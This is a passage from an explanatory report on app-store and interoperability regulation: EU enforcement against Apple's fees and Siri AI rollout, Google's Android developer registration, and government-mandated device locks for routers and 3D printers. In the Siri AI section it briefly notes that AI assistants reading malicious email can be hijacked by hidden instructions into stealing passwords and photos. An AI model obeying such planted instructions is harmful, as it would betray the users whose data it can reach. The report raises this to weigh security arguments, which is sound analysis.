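Developers objected most to the Core Technology Fee, under which Apple charged €0.50 for each "first annual install" of an app above one million a year. A first annual install is the first time an account installs the app in a 12-month period. Someone who reinstalls the app within that period counts only once, but counts again the following year.

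Take a free app with two million first annual installs, from a company too large for the exemptions. The first million cost nothing, and the fee applies to the rest:

(2,000,000 − 1,000,000) × €0.50 = €500,000 a year.

The company owed this fee even if the app earned nothing. Once a developer had accepted the terms that allowed outside distribution, the fee also applied to installs from Apple's own store. A company with a popular free app in the App Store therefore could not try a rival store without becoming liable for its existing users too. If it stayed on Apple's older terms, it did not pay the fee but could not use rival stores.

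Rival stores did not get their first million installs free, so a store with two million first annual installs would have owed €1 million for the store app alone. AltStore PAL, which began as a small project, passed the cost on to its users at €1.50 a year until a grant from Epic let it drop the charge in August 2024. Apple exempted developers with less than €10 million in annual worldwide revenue and some other groups, so the fee fell on larger companies and on stores rather than on hobbyists' apps.

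On 1 October 2026 Apple replaced the fee with a Core Technology Commission of 5% on digital sales in apps from outside the App Store. The same free app now owes nothing if it sells nothing. Advertising income does not appear among the sales that Apple counts, so an app that lives on advertisements should owe nothing either. For an app that does sell subscriptions or extras, the result depends on how much it sells:

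| Annual digital sales of an app with two million first annual installs | Core Technology Fee (2024 terms) | Core Technology Commission (since October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None | €500,000 | €0 |
| €1 million | €500,000 | €50,000 |
| €10 million | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| €20 million | €500,000 | €1 million |

The change helps free apps most and costs high-earning ones more. It also removes the risk, which was hard to plan for, that a free app could suddenly become popular and run up a large bill with no income to pay it.

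The 5% also applies to web purchases if the user follows a link in the app and buys within seven days. Developers and rival stores have to report all these transactions to Apple, including those that didn't end in a sale. Stores can avoid the commission on their access charges if they earn less than €10 million a year worldwide and have taken less than €1 million in such charges in total.

### From the 2025 fine to the 2026 terms

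The Commission has fined Apple once under the Act, for restricting "steering" rather than sideloading. In *Case DMA.100109* (2025), dated 23 April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaking Article 5(4), which requires gatekeepers to let developers, free of charge, tell their customers about cheaper offers elsewhere and make contracts with them. Apple restricted such messages inside apps and charged a commission on the resulting sales.

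On the same day, the Commission sent Apple separate preliminary findings about sideloading. According to Euronext, the complaint was that Apple's conditions, including the Core Technology Fee, discouraged developers from using other channels. The Commission also objected to the eligibility rules for stores and the number of steps users had to go through. These findings are provisional, Apple can reply to them, and they have not led to a fine so far.

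Apple relaxed its steering rules in late June 2025 to avoid further penalties, and then challenged the fine in court, as MacRumors' *Apple Challenges 'Unprecedented' €500M EU Fine Over App Store Steering Rules* (2025) reports. It also promised to move all EU developers to a single set of charges by January 2026, but the per-install fee remained until October. In February 2026 the Ukrainian software company MacPaw closed Setapp Mobile, one of the first rival stores, which offered a collection of apps for a monthly subscription. MacPaw blamed complex and still-changing business terms.

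Apple announced the current terms on 18 August 2026 and said that they resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and distribution. In App Store apps, Apple charges a commission of 26% on most purchases made through its payment system, 20% if the app uses another payment company, and 15% if the app sends the customer to a website. Small developers and some subscriptions get lower rates. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who welcomed the changes and promised to monitor them. The head of Aptoide, a rival store, also praised the end of the per-install fee. KNTS's *EU welcomes Apple’s new App Store terms, Epic calls them junk fees* notes that the Commission's welcome did not close the case, and Epic maintains that the terms still break the law.

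On 8 September, eighteen organisations of developers, publishers, consumers and campaigners sent the Commission an open letter against the deal. They argued that the Commission had set the price of steering at zero in 2025 and was now accepting 15%. They also thought that a permanent 5% charge would stop rival stores from growing large enough to put pressure on Apple. They pointed out that developers can distribute their own programs for Windows and Linux without paying a platform fee. Finally, they complained that the Commission had signalled its acceptance through press statements, which a company can do little to challenge in court, unlike a formal decision.

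The letter's strongest argument is about steering. The 2025 decision let Apple charge only for first bringing a developer and a customer together. The new 15% commission applies to sales within seven days of a tap on a link, and Apple's published terms do not limit it to new customers. The letter's argument on sideloading is harder to make, because Article 6(4) does not require access to be free, so the 5% commission violates it only if the charge makes other channels ineffective. But in 2024 the Commission raised the possibility that the fee could violate Article 6(7), which does require free access, if it is really a charge for using iOS features that every app needs. The Commission has not publicly settled that question, which applies to a commission on sales as much as to a fee per install.

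Article 5(7) also forbids a gatekeeper from making apps use its browser engine, the software that turns a web page's code into what a person sees. Apple now permits other engines in the EU, subject to its authorisation. Levytam (2026) reports in *Coalition Urges EU Action on Apple's iOS Browser Rules* that Firefox developer Mozilla, e-commerce company Shopify and others asked the Commission in November to enforce the Act against Apple's conditions.

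Japan's smartphone law, in full force since December 2025, likewise requires Apple and Google to allow rival app stores. It does not require them to allow app downloads directly from websites, and it gives them more room to justify restrictions on security, privacy or child-protection grounds.

### Interoperability under Article 6(7)

An app from a rival store may still work badly if the device maker reserves the operating system's best functions for its own products. Article 6(7) therefore requires interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another's functions and data. A gatekeeper must give other companies, "free of charge", effective interoperability with "the same hardware and software features" that its own services and devices use. For example, if an iPhone passes notifications to an Apple Watch, it must be able to pass them to another company's watch equally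 well.

This article also has an integrity exception. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) quotes it as allowing "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. The Commission has interpreted the exception narrowly. In a 2025 decision on Apple, it argued that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications and rejected them, leaving only integrity. It also said Apple could not refuse access merely because it did not trust other companies, since nobody outside Apple could check that judgement.

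That decision was one of two that the Commission adopted in March 2025 to specify what Apple had to do. Specification decisions are binding but carry no fine. One listed features that Apple had to open to other companies' watches, headphones and headsets. These include notifications on rival wearables, faster data transfer and easier pairing, according to iphonewalle's *Apple Appeals EU Digital Markets Act Interoperability Rules* (2025). The other set out how Apple must handle developers' requests for access to further features. Apple called the rules bad for its products and users, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025).

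The two decisions have had very different results so far. Apple has built at least some of the named features. Feedbagel's *Apple Blocks Siri AI in EU on iOS 27 and iPadOS 27* notes that iOS 26.3 added proximity pairing for other companies' wearables in the EU, which lets owners connect a device by holding it near the phone. The request procedure has produced little. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* cites a count by the Free Software Foundation Europe, published in March 2026, in which none of 56 formal requests had led Apple to develop a new solution. The count alone doesn't show that Apple was wrong, because some requests may have been unreasonable or asked for functions that already existed. Still, if no requests succeed, developers have little reason to make them, and the Commission cannot write a decision for every feature someone might need.

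### Privacy and the features Apple withholds

Article 6(7) can force Apple to share features it offers but not to offer them, so Apple has been able to comply by keeping some out of the EU. Since 2024, it has withheld iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from a Mac. The Next Web reports that Apple also delayed its first set of AI features in the EU, from October 2024 to April 2025.

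The most serious dispute of this kind began in June 2026. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple announced that EU iPhones and iPads would not get Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that can act inside other apps. Apple argued that it would have to give any company's assistant the same access, including the ability to read and send messages, buy things and open files. It pointed to research in which attackers had hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. As a compromise, Apple proposed that rival assistants reach these functions through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent. It wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

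Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, however, described the offer as simply a request for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance on iPhones (Associated Press, 2026). By 1 July the two sides were having a "constructive exchange" about a launch, according to Europa Press' *Apple y la Comisión Europea mantienen un "intercambio constructivo"* (2026).

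Apple's security concern is valid, because an assistant that reads a malicious email may follow instructions hidden in it, and one with access to every app could do much more damage than an ordinary app. But Siri AI has the same weakness, so the risk is a better argument for strict safeguards on all assistants than for giving Apple's a head start. Apple is offering Siri AI in the EU on Macs, where the Act does not require Apple to share. Mac owners can already let an outside program read their files and control other apps, so Apple accepts some of this risk on its own computers.

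Apple has a stronger privacy argument about companies that make money from personal data. In December 2024 it complained that Meta had made 15 requests for access and warned that Meta could read people's messages and emails. Consent is a weak protection if users do not understand how much a notification feed reveals. The usual reply is that EU data protection law still applies to whoever receives the data. Gallagher (2025), in *EU*, reports that the Commission answered Apple's criticism in October 2025 by saying that the Act does not require companies to lower their privacy or security standards. Writing for EFF, Budington (2026) argues in *European Court* that interoperability lets users, rather than manufacturers, decide which application serves them best.

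### Apple's court challenges

Apple's first attempt to overturn Article 6(7) failed on 8 July 2026. It had asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul its designation as a gatekeeper, and argued that the interoperability duty was disproportionate and infringed its right to property. At the hearing in October 2025, Apple spoke of "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens", according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025).

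The court upheld the designation for the App Store and iOS but did not decide whether Article 6(7) is lawful. It found that Apple could not challenge the article in that case because the article only sets out what a company must do after designation and has no direct legal connection to the designation itself. The court also rejected Apple's claim that its stores for phones, tablets, computers, watches and televisions were five separate services, since all of them connect developers with users.

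The court decided how to classify a store and gave device owners no new right to install anything. FSFE, which intervened on the Commission's side, welcomed the second finding as a step towards the "device neutrality" it campaigns for, but that interpretation goes well beyond what the court decided.

Apple responded that the Act "goes beyond what is lawful and proportionate", PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. It had two months and ten days from notification to appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, but no appeal seems to have become public. In any case, Apple will have another opportunity in a second action, which it began in May 2025 against the March 2025 specification decisions and which FSFE's *DMA* lists as ongoing. MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) summarises Apple's argument that the Commission exceeded its powers and breached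 the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Crofts's *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing* (2026) reads the July judgment as a matter of timing, which seems right. The specification decisions rest directly on Article 6(7), so the court will find it harder to avoid the question there.

### Opening Android to rival AI assistants

Eight days after the judgment, the Commission applied Article 6(7) to AI on Android. Its decision requires Google to give competing AI assistants access to functions that its own assistant, Gemini, already uses. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* counts 11 features. Users will be able to call up another company's assistant by voice, and that assistant will be able to see the screen, carry out tasks in other apps and run in the background. Companies will also be able to install and run their own AI models on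 the phone, on the same terms as Google's. Google has to include most of the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027, according to BTW Media, but has until August 2028 for the feature that listens constantly for a wake word.

Wolters Kluwer compares the decision with the April 2026 draft and finds that the Commission gave Google more control. Five features now require certification, including reading data from other apps, controlling the screen and changing system settings. An assistant needs roughly these functions to act on a person's behalf. Google, or a body that it approves, will decide whether an assistant qualifies. Among other criteria, the assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software that acts by itself. Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that can cause serious and immediate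 harm to users.

The certification applies to what an assistant may see and do in other parts of the phone's system. Running one's own model on the phone is not among the restricted features.

The analysis criticises this as contradicting the 2025 decision on Apple, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from interoperability. It also doubts that officials can check such vague criteria. More charitably, it suggests that the Commission sees an AI assistant as riskier than headphones, which is plausible and supports part of Apple's point about Siri AI. Apple can also complain that Gemini keeps its full access to Android while rivals wait until 2027, which is close to the head start that the Commission refused to give Siri. However, Gemini was already on the phones, so equal treatment from the first day would have taken functions away from people who used them.

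According to Digital Policy Alert, Google also asked the General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in whole or in part.

### Take-up and harm

Rival iPhone app stores remain niche in the EU, though public figures on how many people use them are scarce. Epic, AltStore PAL and Aptoide run stores there, and *Fortnite* returned to iPhones in the EU in August 2024 after a four-year absence. Another store, Setapp Mobile, closed after less than two years.

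Critics of the Act can conclude that few people wanted sideloading, and its supporters that Apple's terms suppressed it. Both are probably partly right. Epic's figures show that simpler screens kept many more users, and the per-install fee gave large developers a strong reason to stay away. But Android has always allowed sideloading without such a fee, and most people still get their apps from Google's store. That comparison is imperfect, because a US jury found in 2023 that Google had illegally protected its store's monopoly. The terms of October 2026 should give better evidence. If rival stores are still tiny after a couple of years without the fee, lack of demand will look like the more important reason.

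There is also little evidence on harm. In its August announcement, Apple warns about criminals who distribute apps through websites but does not cite a case in which this happened on an EU iPhone. The best evidence for its concern comes from other systems. Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, testified in 2021 that the Mac had more malware than Apple found acceptable. Google has reported finding over 50 times more malware among Android apps from the internet than in its own store, and gives this as a reason for its plan to make app developers register. Malware also gets into official stores. In early 2025 the security company Kaspersky found apps in the App Store that searched people's photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

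The figures from Macs and Android are weak evidence about the EU's iPhones, because both systems let owners install unreviewed apps. Likewise, the lack of a known malware outbreak in the EU supports sideloading with Apple's review, but does not establish that sideloading without it would be equally safe.

Low take-up may also understate the value of a second route for developers whose apps Apple bans from its own store. But that route still depends on Apple's notarization. In July 2025 the developer of iTorrent, a file-sharing app, found that he could no longer distribute it through AltStore PAL. Apple later said it had withdrawn the app's notarization to comply with government sanctions rules. AltStore PAL was still willing to offer the app but could not do so without Apple's signature.

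## Android's developer registration and the campaign against it

Android developers sign their apps with keys they generate themselves, and Android has never required Google's signature on every app. A phone uses the developer's signature mainly to check that an update comes from the same source as the version it replaces. For most of Android's history, owners could install an app from anyone, including an anonymous developer, after accepting a warning. During 2027, however, most Android phones will begin to block apps from developers who have not registered with Google, unless the owner first completes a procedure that takes at least a day.

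### From the announcement to the worldwide rollout

Suzanne Frey, a Google vice-president, announced on 25 August 2025 that any app installed on a certified Android device would have to come from a verified developer (Frey, 2025, *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*). The rule would apply in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026 and in other countries from 2027. It would cover every source of apps, including a developer's own website. Google certifies devices to run its apps and services, and nearly all Android phones outside China are certified.

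Free software groups protested within weeks. Google had already promised a simpler account for students and hobbyists, and in November 2025 it said it would also give experienced users a way to install unregistered apps. It published the steps of this "advanced flow" in March 2026, when it opened registration to all developers. In June it limited the first phase to seven app stores: its own and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion.

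That phase began on 30 September 2026. On 19 November Google announced that the worldwide rollout would start in January (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). It will begin with the same seven stores and widen over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

| Start | Where | Install sources covered |
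|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand | Seven app stores |
| January 2027 | Worldwide | The same seven stores |
| Later in 2027 | Worldwide | Every source, including websites and independent stores |

### What a developer must supply

A developer who wants to reach the general public needs a full account, which requires a legal name and address, an email address, a phone number, a government identity document and a one-time fee of $25. An organisation also needs a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit business identifier that can take up to 28 days to obtain.

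The developer then registers each app. According to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*, this requires the app's package name (a unique label such as "org.example.notes") and the fingerprint of its signing certificate (a short code that identifies the developer's key). If the package name is already in use, the developer must prove ownership by signing a file with the matching private key.

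The European Pirate Party's *Policy Position Paper on Google's Android Developer Verification Requirement* (2026) warns that a breach of this registry could endanger the integrity of every registered app. That seems overstated, because neither a fingerprint nor a signed file reveals the private key. But a thief would get a valuable list of the names and addresses of people who write Android apps.

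Students and hobbyists can use a "limited distribution account", which requires no fee or identity document. It lets them share apps with up to 50 devices, a limit Google has raised from 20.

### How a phone decides

In June 2026 Google began adding a new system service to most Android phones to check registrations, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). Updates arrive through Google Play services, the Google software that runs in the background on certified phones, so the rule can reach phones with Android 7, which dates from 2016. Google's *Frequently asked questions* gives the main exceptions. Once the rule covers every source, a phone will decide roughly as follows:

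1. If the phone is uncertified, or is physically in a country under comprehensive sanctions, no check takes place.
2. If the app comes from an employer's store on a managed phone, or through Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool for installing apps from a connected computer, the phone accepts it without registration.
3. In other cases the service looks for the app's package name and key in Google's registry. If a verified developer has registered them, the app installs as before.
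4. If not, the phone refuses the app, unless it is one of the devices on a hobbyist's limited account or its owner has completed the advanced flow.

To complete the advanced flow, the owner turns on developer mode by tapping the phone's build number seven times, then switches on a setting for unverified apps. The owner answers a prompt about whether anyone is coaching them, enters the PIN and restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection a scammer might be using. After 24 hours, the owner confirms their identity with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN and allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Each such app still brings up a warning, which the owner can dismiss by tapping "Install Anyway".

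Owners can turn developer mode off afterwards, which matters because some banking apps will not run while it is on. But if an owner later disables the advanced flow, unregistered apps already on the phone can update only through ADB.

### Google's evidence

Google mainly wants to stop scams in which a caller frightens someone into installing an app that steals their banking details. Google can take such an app down, but an anonymous criminal can soon release another. Registration would make this harder, because the criminal would need a new identity as well as a new app. Brazil's banking federation and government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan.

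Google's figure of over 50 times more malware outside its store came from its own analysis. By March 2026 the figure had risen to 90 times, according to daily.dev's *Android developer verification*, a summary of a later Google post. When Google announced the first figure, it did not explain its method, give the number of apps or phones in the analysis, define malware, or say whether it was comparing apps or installations.

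Google Play plausibly has much less malware, since Google screens its apps. But Google Play has both screening and identity checks, and many websites have neither, so the comparison cannot show how much the identity checks contribute. Frey wrote that Google had seen "firsthand" how the checks helped after it introduced them on Google Play in 2023, but gave no before-and-after figures.

Google's *Android developer verification* also cites a 2025 report by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, in which 57% of the adults surveyed had experienced a scam in the past year. The report put worldwide losses at $442 billion. These figures cover all kinds of scams, including many that involve no app, so they don't show how much fraud registration would prevent.

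Criminals may also register with somebody else's identity. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky found Google Play developer accounts on sale for $60 to $200, although Google has since tightened its identity checks. The first phase in four countries will not show how well the rule works, because it does not cover the websites and message links that phone scammers can send their victims. There should be better evidence once the rule covers those sources.

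### Volunteer projects and F-Droid

F-Droid, the catalogue of free Android apps, normally compiles each app from public source code and signs the result with its own key. In September 2025, F-Droid said that it could not force developers to register. It also refused to register their package names itself, since that would mean taking over the right to distribute their apps. It predicted that the rule would end the project. F-Droid cannot count how many people would lose access because it does not track its users, according to *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* (Ticong, 2025).

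Even a developer who registers can have problems distributing an app. In *Moving to distributing self-signed APKs*, a post on F-Droid's forum, the developer of the app Orgro says he registered its package name with his own key. F-Droid signs its copies of Orgro with a different key, so phones might block them even though Google knows who wrote the app. F-Droid can distribute the developer's own signed version, but only if the copy it compiles from the source code matches that version exactly. The developer was asking how to produce a matching build on his Mac.

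Google lets a developer register several keys for one app, so F-Droid and a willing author might be able to register both their keys. It has also published a guide for apps in open-source catalogues. Neither measure helps if an app's author has lost interest, cannot be found or refuses to deal with Google. F-Droid is still developing its store, however. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, describes a rewritten version, announced in September 2026 under a banner warning about the rule.

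### Anonymity, sanctions and the single list

Many developers of privacy tools work under pseudonyms, some of them for their own safety. EFF argues that the identity requirement has little to do with whether an app is safe, and asks why Google wants a database of almost every Android developer. The European Pirate Party fears that hostile governments could use legal demands to obtain the identities of people who write anti-censorship tools. Google replies that it uses the information only to verify identity and register apps, and handles it under its privacy policy, but that policy does not protect developers from a valid court order. A limited account avoids the identity check but allows installation on only 50 devices, far too few for an app meant to help people across a whole country.

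Sanctions also prevent developers in some countries from registering, because US law forbids Google to do business with people there. Google does not run the check on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, so a developer in Iran, for example, could still distribute an app to people there. Iranians abroad would need the advanced flow to install it.

Opponents also object to one company keeping the only list of registered developers. More than thirty organisations signed an open letter in February 2026, and TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google to reverse* reports their warning that Google could disable any app in the Android ecosystem. Registration requires some of this power, because Google cannot keep out repeat offenders unless it can remove developers from the list or refuse to add them.

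In September 2021 Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, from their Russian stores after the government threatened their staff with prosecution. Android users could still install the app from elsewhere. Under Android's new registration system, a government could also demand that Google cancel such an app's registration. Users could then install it only through the advanced flow or ADB.

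So far, Google seems to keep the registry separate from its store's rules. Google tells developers that it does not automatically register apps it has suspended from Google Play for policy reasons, but that they can register these apps manually. An app banned from the store can therefore remain installable from other sources. This separation is Google's own policy, which it could change.

### The claim that there is no opt-out

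Owners can opt out of the block through the advanced flow, which Google began releasing in August 2026, and those with a computer can also use ADB without waiting. *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, a page from the opposition campaign Keep Android Open, nevertheless warns that the block will apply to "every app and every device, worldwide, with no opt-out". The same page lists the steps of the advanced flow but dismisses it as existing only in a blog post and mock-ups.

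The claim is closer to the truth for developers. Those who refuse to register can still publish their apps, but ordinary users can install them only after a day-long process of changing their phone's settings.

The campaign's argument that the opt-out may not last is stronger. Google has promised to let power users install unregistered apps using the advanced flow, but the campaign points out that this flow runs through Google Play services, so Google could tighten or remove it without updating the operating system or asking owners.

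It is also unclear how many people will complete the procedure, and Google seems to have published no figures. Epic's experience with rival iPhone stores in the EU, where most users gave up partway through Apple's original steps, suggests that a 24-hour wait will put off many people who want an app. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, cites a poll in which 82% of respondents thought the procedure was overkill or made Android less open, but they were readers of a site for Android enthusiasts, who were always likely to dislike it.

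### What the protest changed

Protest probably led Google to add the advanced flow. The August 2025 announcement included nothing like it, and Google says it built the feature after hearing from power users. Google has also delayed the check on direct sideloading until 2027, but it presented the narrower first phase as cooperation with other stores, not as a concession.

The campaign has failed to get Google to withdraw the requirement, which was its main demand. According to Wikipedia's *Keep Android Open*, more than sixty organisations had signed the open letter by late April 2026. Keep Android Open also asked developers to boycott registration, but Google reported in November that registered apps accounted for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Many small projects could still be unregistered, because a few popular apps make up a large share of installs. But with registered apps making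 up so many installs, a boycott is unlikely to stop Google.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Pirate Party argues that registration breaches the sideloading rule in Article 6(4) of the EU's Digital Markets Act by making Google an unavoidable intermediary, and it has made a submission to the European Commission's review of the Act. In its resolution of 30 April 2026, *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act*, the European Parliament cited Google's plan as an example of a requirement that "may conflict" with Article 6(4) and asked the Commission to investigate whether such measures are strictly necessary and proportionate.

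The resolution does not bind the Commission, which does not seem to have opened a case about registration. The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Act in July 2026, but for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers who use Google Play, according to *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026). No court seems to have ruled on registration either.

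Google would have a reasonable defence. It does not review the apps, and owners can override the check, so its rule is much looser than Apple's notarization, which the Commission has so far left in place. But the Act's exception for optional security settings would not help, because Google's check is on by default. Google would probably have to show that registration protects the integrity of the operating system. That is harder to show for scams that trick victims into handing over a password, because the phone itself works as designed.

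Google's settlement with Epic in March 2026 may weaken its case further. Google agreed to let rival stores apply for certification, which makes installation easier for their users, but developers in those stores still have to register individually. The European Pirate Party argues that if security is the aim, certifying a store should be enough, since trusted stores already vet their apps. Google could answer that an offender expelled from one store might move to another, and that a shared registry would catch this.

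### Comparison with licensing AI developers

Google's registry is the closest working model of a permission system for software authors. It ties each program to a person or organisation through a cryptographic key, makes phones check the registry before installing anything, and lets one body withdraw approval everywhere. Within about eight months of opening registration, Google had covered almost all installs, and it is applying the rule to phones people bought years earlier. It needed no new law because it already controlled software on those phones. A government that wanted to license AI developers would need most of the same components.

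But Google checks only who a developer is and which key they hold. Frey compared the process to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening. Anyone who can legally deal with Google, has an identity document and pays $25 can qualify, and Google does not ask what the program does. An AI licence would have to depend on what the applicant planned to build, how much computing power it would take and what precautions they had in place. Someone would have to set standards for these and examine each applicant, and a list of names and keys would help little with either.

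An AI licence would also have to apply earlier than Google's check. Google checks a program when it reaches somebody's phone, but a licence would have to apply while the developer was still training the model, usually on machines the developer owns or rents. Google deliberately lets developers use ADB to run their own unregistered programs at that stage. A government that copied this exemption would let unlicensed developers train whatever they liked, but without it, programmers would need permission even to test their own code.

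## Government safety rules for routers, 3D printers and operating systems

Companies chose most of the locks described so far, but governments have also wanted to restrict ordinary equipment for public safety, as Cory Doctorow predicted. A US regulator tried to keep Wi-Fi routers from interfering with airport radar, several states considered requiring 3D printers to block the printing of guns, and California decided that operating systems should provide apps with their users' ages. A restriction on AI development would take a similar form, with officials deciding how a general-purpose machine must behave and manufacturers building in that behavior.

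### Routers and weather radar

Many large US airports have a weather radar that detects wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft during take-off or landing. These radars share part of the 5 GHz radio band with Wi-Fi. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, allows routers on those frequencies only if they detect radar signals and switch to another channel to avoid them. From 2009, US officials traced interference with the radars to wireless equipment, mostly outdoor transmitters run by internet providers. Some operators had switched off the radar detection or chosen settings meant for another country.

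In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers to secure the software in 5 GHz devices so that third parties could not make them transmit outside their approved limits. The rule covered only the radio. But in guidance from March 2015, the FCC told companies seeking approval to explain how they protected a device against third-party firmware, and named DD-WRT, a free replacement for the software on many home routers, as an example. Manufacturers could easily conclude that the FCC wanted them to block DD-WRT.

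Manufacturers had reason to lock the whole router because one firmware file usually contains the entire system, including the driver that sets the radio's channel, power and country. An owner who can replace the file can change those settings too. Manufacturers could instead have put the limits in the radio chip, where new firmware couldn't change them, but that required help from chip suppliers. Checking a signature on the whole file was cheaper and satisfied the FCC just as well. It also stopped owners from fixing security holes in abandoned models, even though those fixes had nothing to do with radar.

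In October 2015 about 260 network engineers and researchers, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, asked the FCC to require manufacturers to publish the source code that controls the radio instead. They argued that outsiders could then find and fix flaws that manufacturers ignored. The following month the FCC's chief engineer wrote that the agency had never meant to ban replacement firmware. The agency rewrote the guidance to remove the mention of DD-WRT and ask only about the radio settings.

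Even after the correction, TP-Link, one of the largest router makers, confirmed in early 2016 that it was restricting the firmware on new US models, and blamed the FCC's rules. Other companies complied without a full lock. Linksys worked with its chip supplier to keep a popular line of routers open, and Asus said it would keep supporting people who modify its devices, according to Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016). These examples contradict EFF's claim that the FCC's policy had locked open-source developers out of wireless routers "entirely".

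On 1 August 2016 the FCC announced a settlement with TP-Link over a different problem. Some TP-Link routers let owners select another country in the settings and then transmit on certain channels with more power than the US allows. Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation* reports that the company agreed to pay a $200,000 fine and to work with open-source developers and Wi-Fi chip makers so that customers could install third-party firmware. The lawyers at CommLawBlog (2016) thought the fine rather high for this kind of violation but found it more unusual that TP-Link must share information with outside developers. Next TV's *FCC Settles WiFi Router Power Investigation* quotes an FCC statement repeating that manufacturers must protect the radio settings and adding that users may otherwise customise their routers.

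The violation involved the older 2.4 GHz band, so the 5 GHz rule that TP-Link had blamed did not apply. TP-Link had shipped the offending setting itself, so locking out third-party firmware would not have prevented the violation. In the settlement, the company promised only to work towards allowing third-party firmware, although EFF's announcement said it was required to allow it. The agreement bound no other manufacturer, and the 2014 rule stayed in force. Companies may still lock a whole router in the US, but they can no longer plausibly claim that the FCC forces them to.

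### The EU's power over radio software

The EU put a broader power into its Radio Equipment Directive, which has applied since June 2016. Under Article 3(3)(i), equipment may have to accept software only after someone has shown that the hardware and software together comply with the directive. Anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth counts as radio equipment, including nearly every phone and laptop. But the article has no effect until the European Commission adopts a further act naming the categories of equipment it covers.

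FSFE campaigned against what it called the "Radio Lockdown Directive". It argued that manufacturers would block all outside software, because volunteers could not afford to have every version of their firmware assessed on every device. The directive's preamble says that manufacturers should not abuse such checks to keep out independent software, but a preamble creates no duty that owners can enforce.

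The Commission set up an expert group and consulted the public on using the power, but it does not seem to have adopted an act under Article 3(3)(i) in the ten years since. It has activated other parts of Article 3(3), including cybersecurity requirements that took effect in August 2025. It could still activate this one without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member governments could object. Article 3(3)(i) would be a poor legal basis for blocking AI software because it concerns compliance with rules for radio equipment, but activating it could leave many more devices with the kind of software lock that such a block would need.

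### How a printer would detect a gun

A person with a 3D printer can download a gun design and print most of it in plastic at home, without a background check or a traceable serial number. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2026), an analysis of the state's blocking bill, cites a report by the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. It also mentions a San Jose teenager found with 27 printed guns.

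When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, his office also reported a decline in "ghost guns", or guns without serial numbers. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports that the number California police recovered as crime guns fell by 17% in 2025 and has fallen by 37% since 2021. Both this decline and the tenfold rise in the committee's analysis can be real, because many ghost guns come from kits of parts, which California restricted in 2022. Printing may have grown as kits became harder to get. The tenfold rise could also have started from very few guns, but the committee's analysis does not include the underlying counts.

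Printing usually starts with a 3D model. A program called a slicer divides the model into layers and turns it into geometric code, a list of movements for the printer, which the printer's firmware then carries out. The June 2026 version of the California bill described two main places to put a check:

- In the firmware, the printer would examine all the code it received and refuse any job that would make a gun or certain gun parts.
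- In the slicer, the software would examine the model first, and the printer would accept code only from that slicer.

The slicer option resembles an iPhone's code signing. Either design would need locked firmware, because an owner could otherwise install a version without the check. The bill allowed other designs suited to open-source printers, but only if they were at least as hard to defeat.

The software had to recognise gun files that people commonly share online, including modified versions, and receive updates as new designs appeared. California's Department of Justice would set acceptable error rates for missed guns and for lawful objects blocked by mistake. The department could not require the software to catch every gun or be impossible to evade.

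### Error rates and evasion

EFF argues that people can easily get around software that blocks gun printing by altering a file, splitting it into pieces or finishing the part after printing. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a hand drill, which is shaped somewhat like a gun. If the software allows drills, gun designers will make their guns look like drills. Many photocopiers can refuse to copy banknotes because central banks print a recognisable pattern on them, whereas gun designers want their designs to go unrecognised.

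Even accurate software would block many lawful prints, because so few jobs involve guns. Suppose that people send a million jobs to their printers, of which 100 are for gun parts, and that the software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

Gun parts blocked: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Lawful jobs blocked: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

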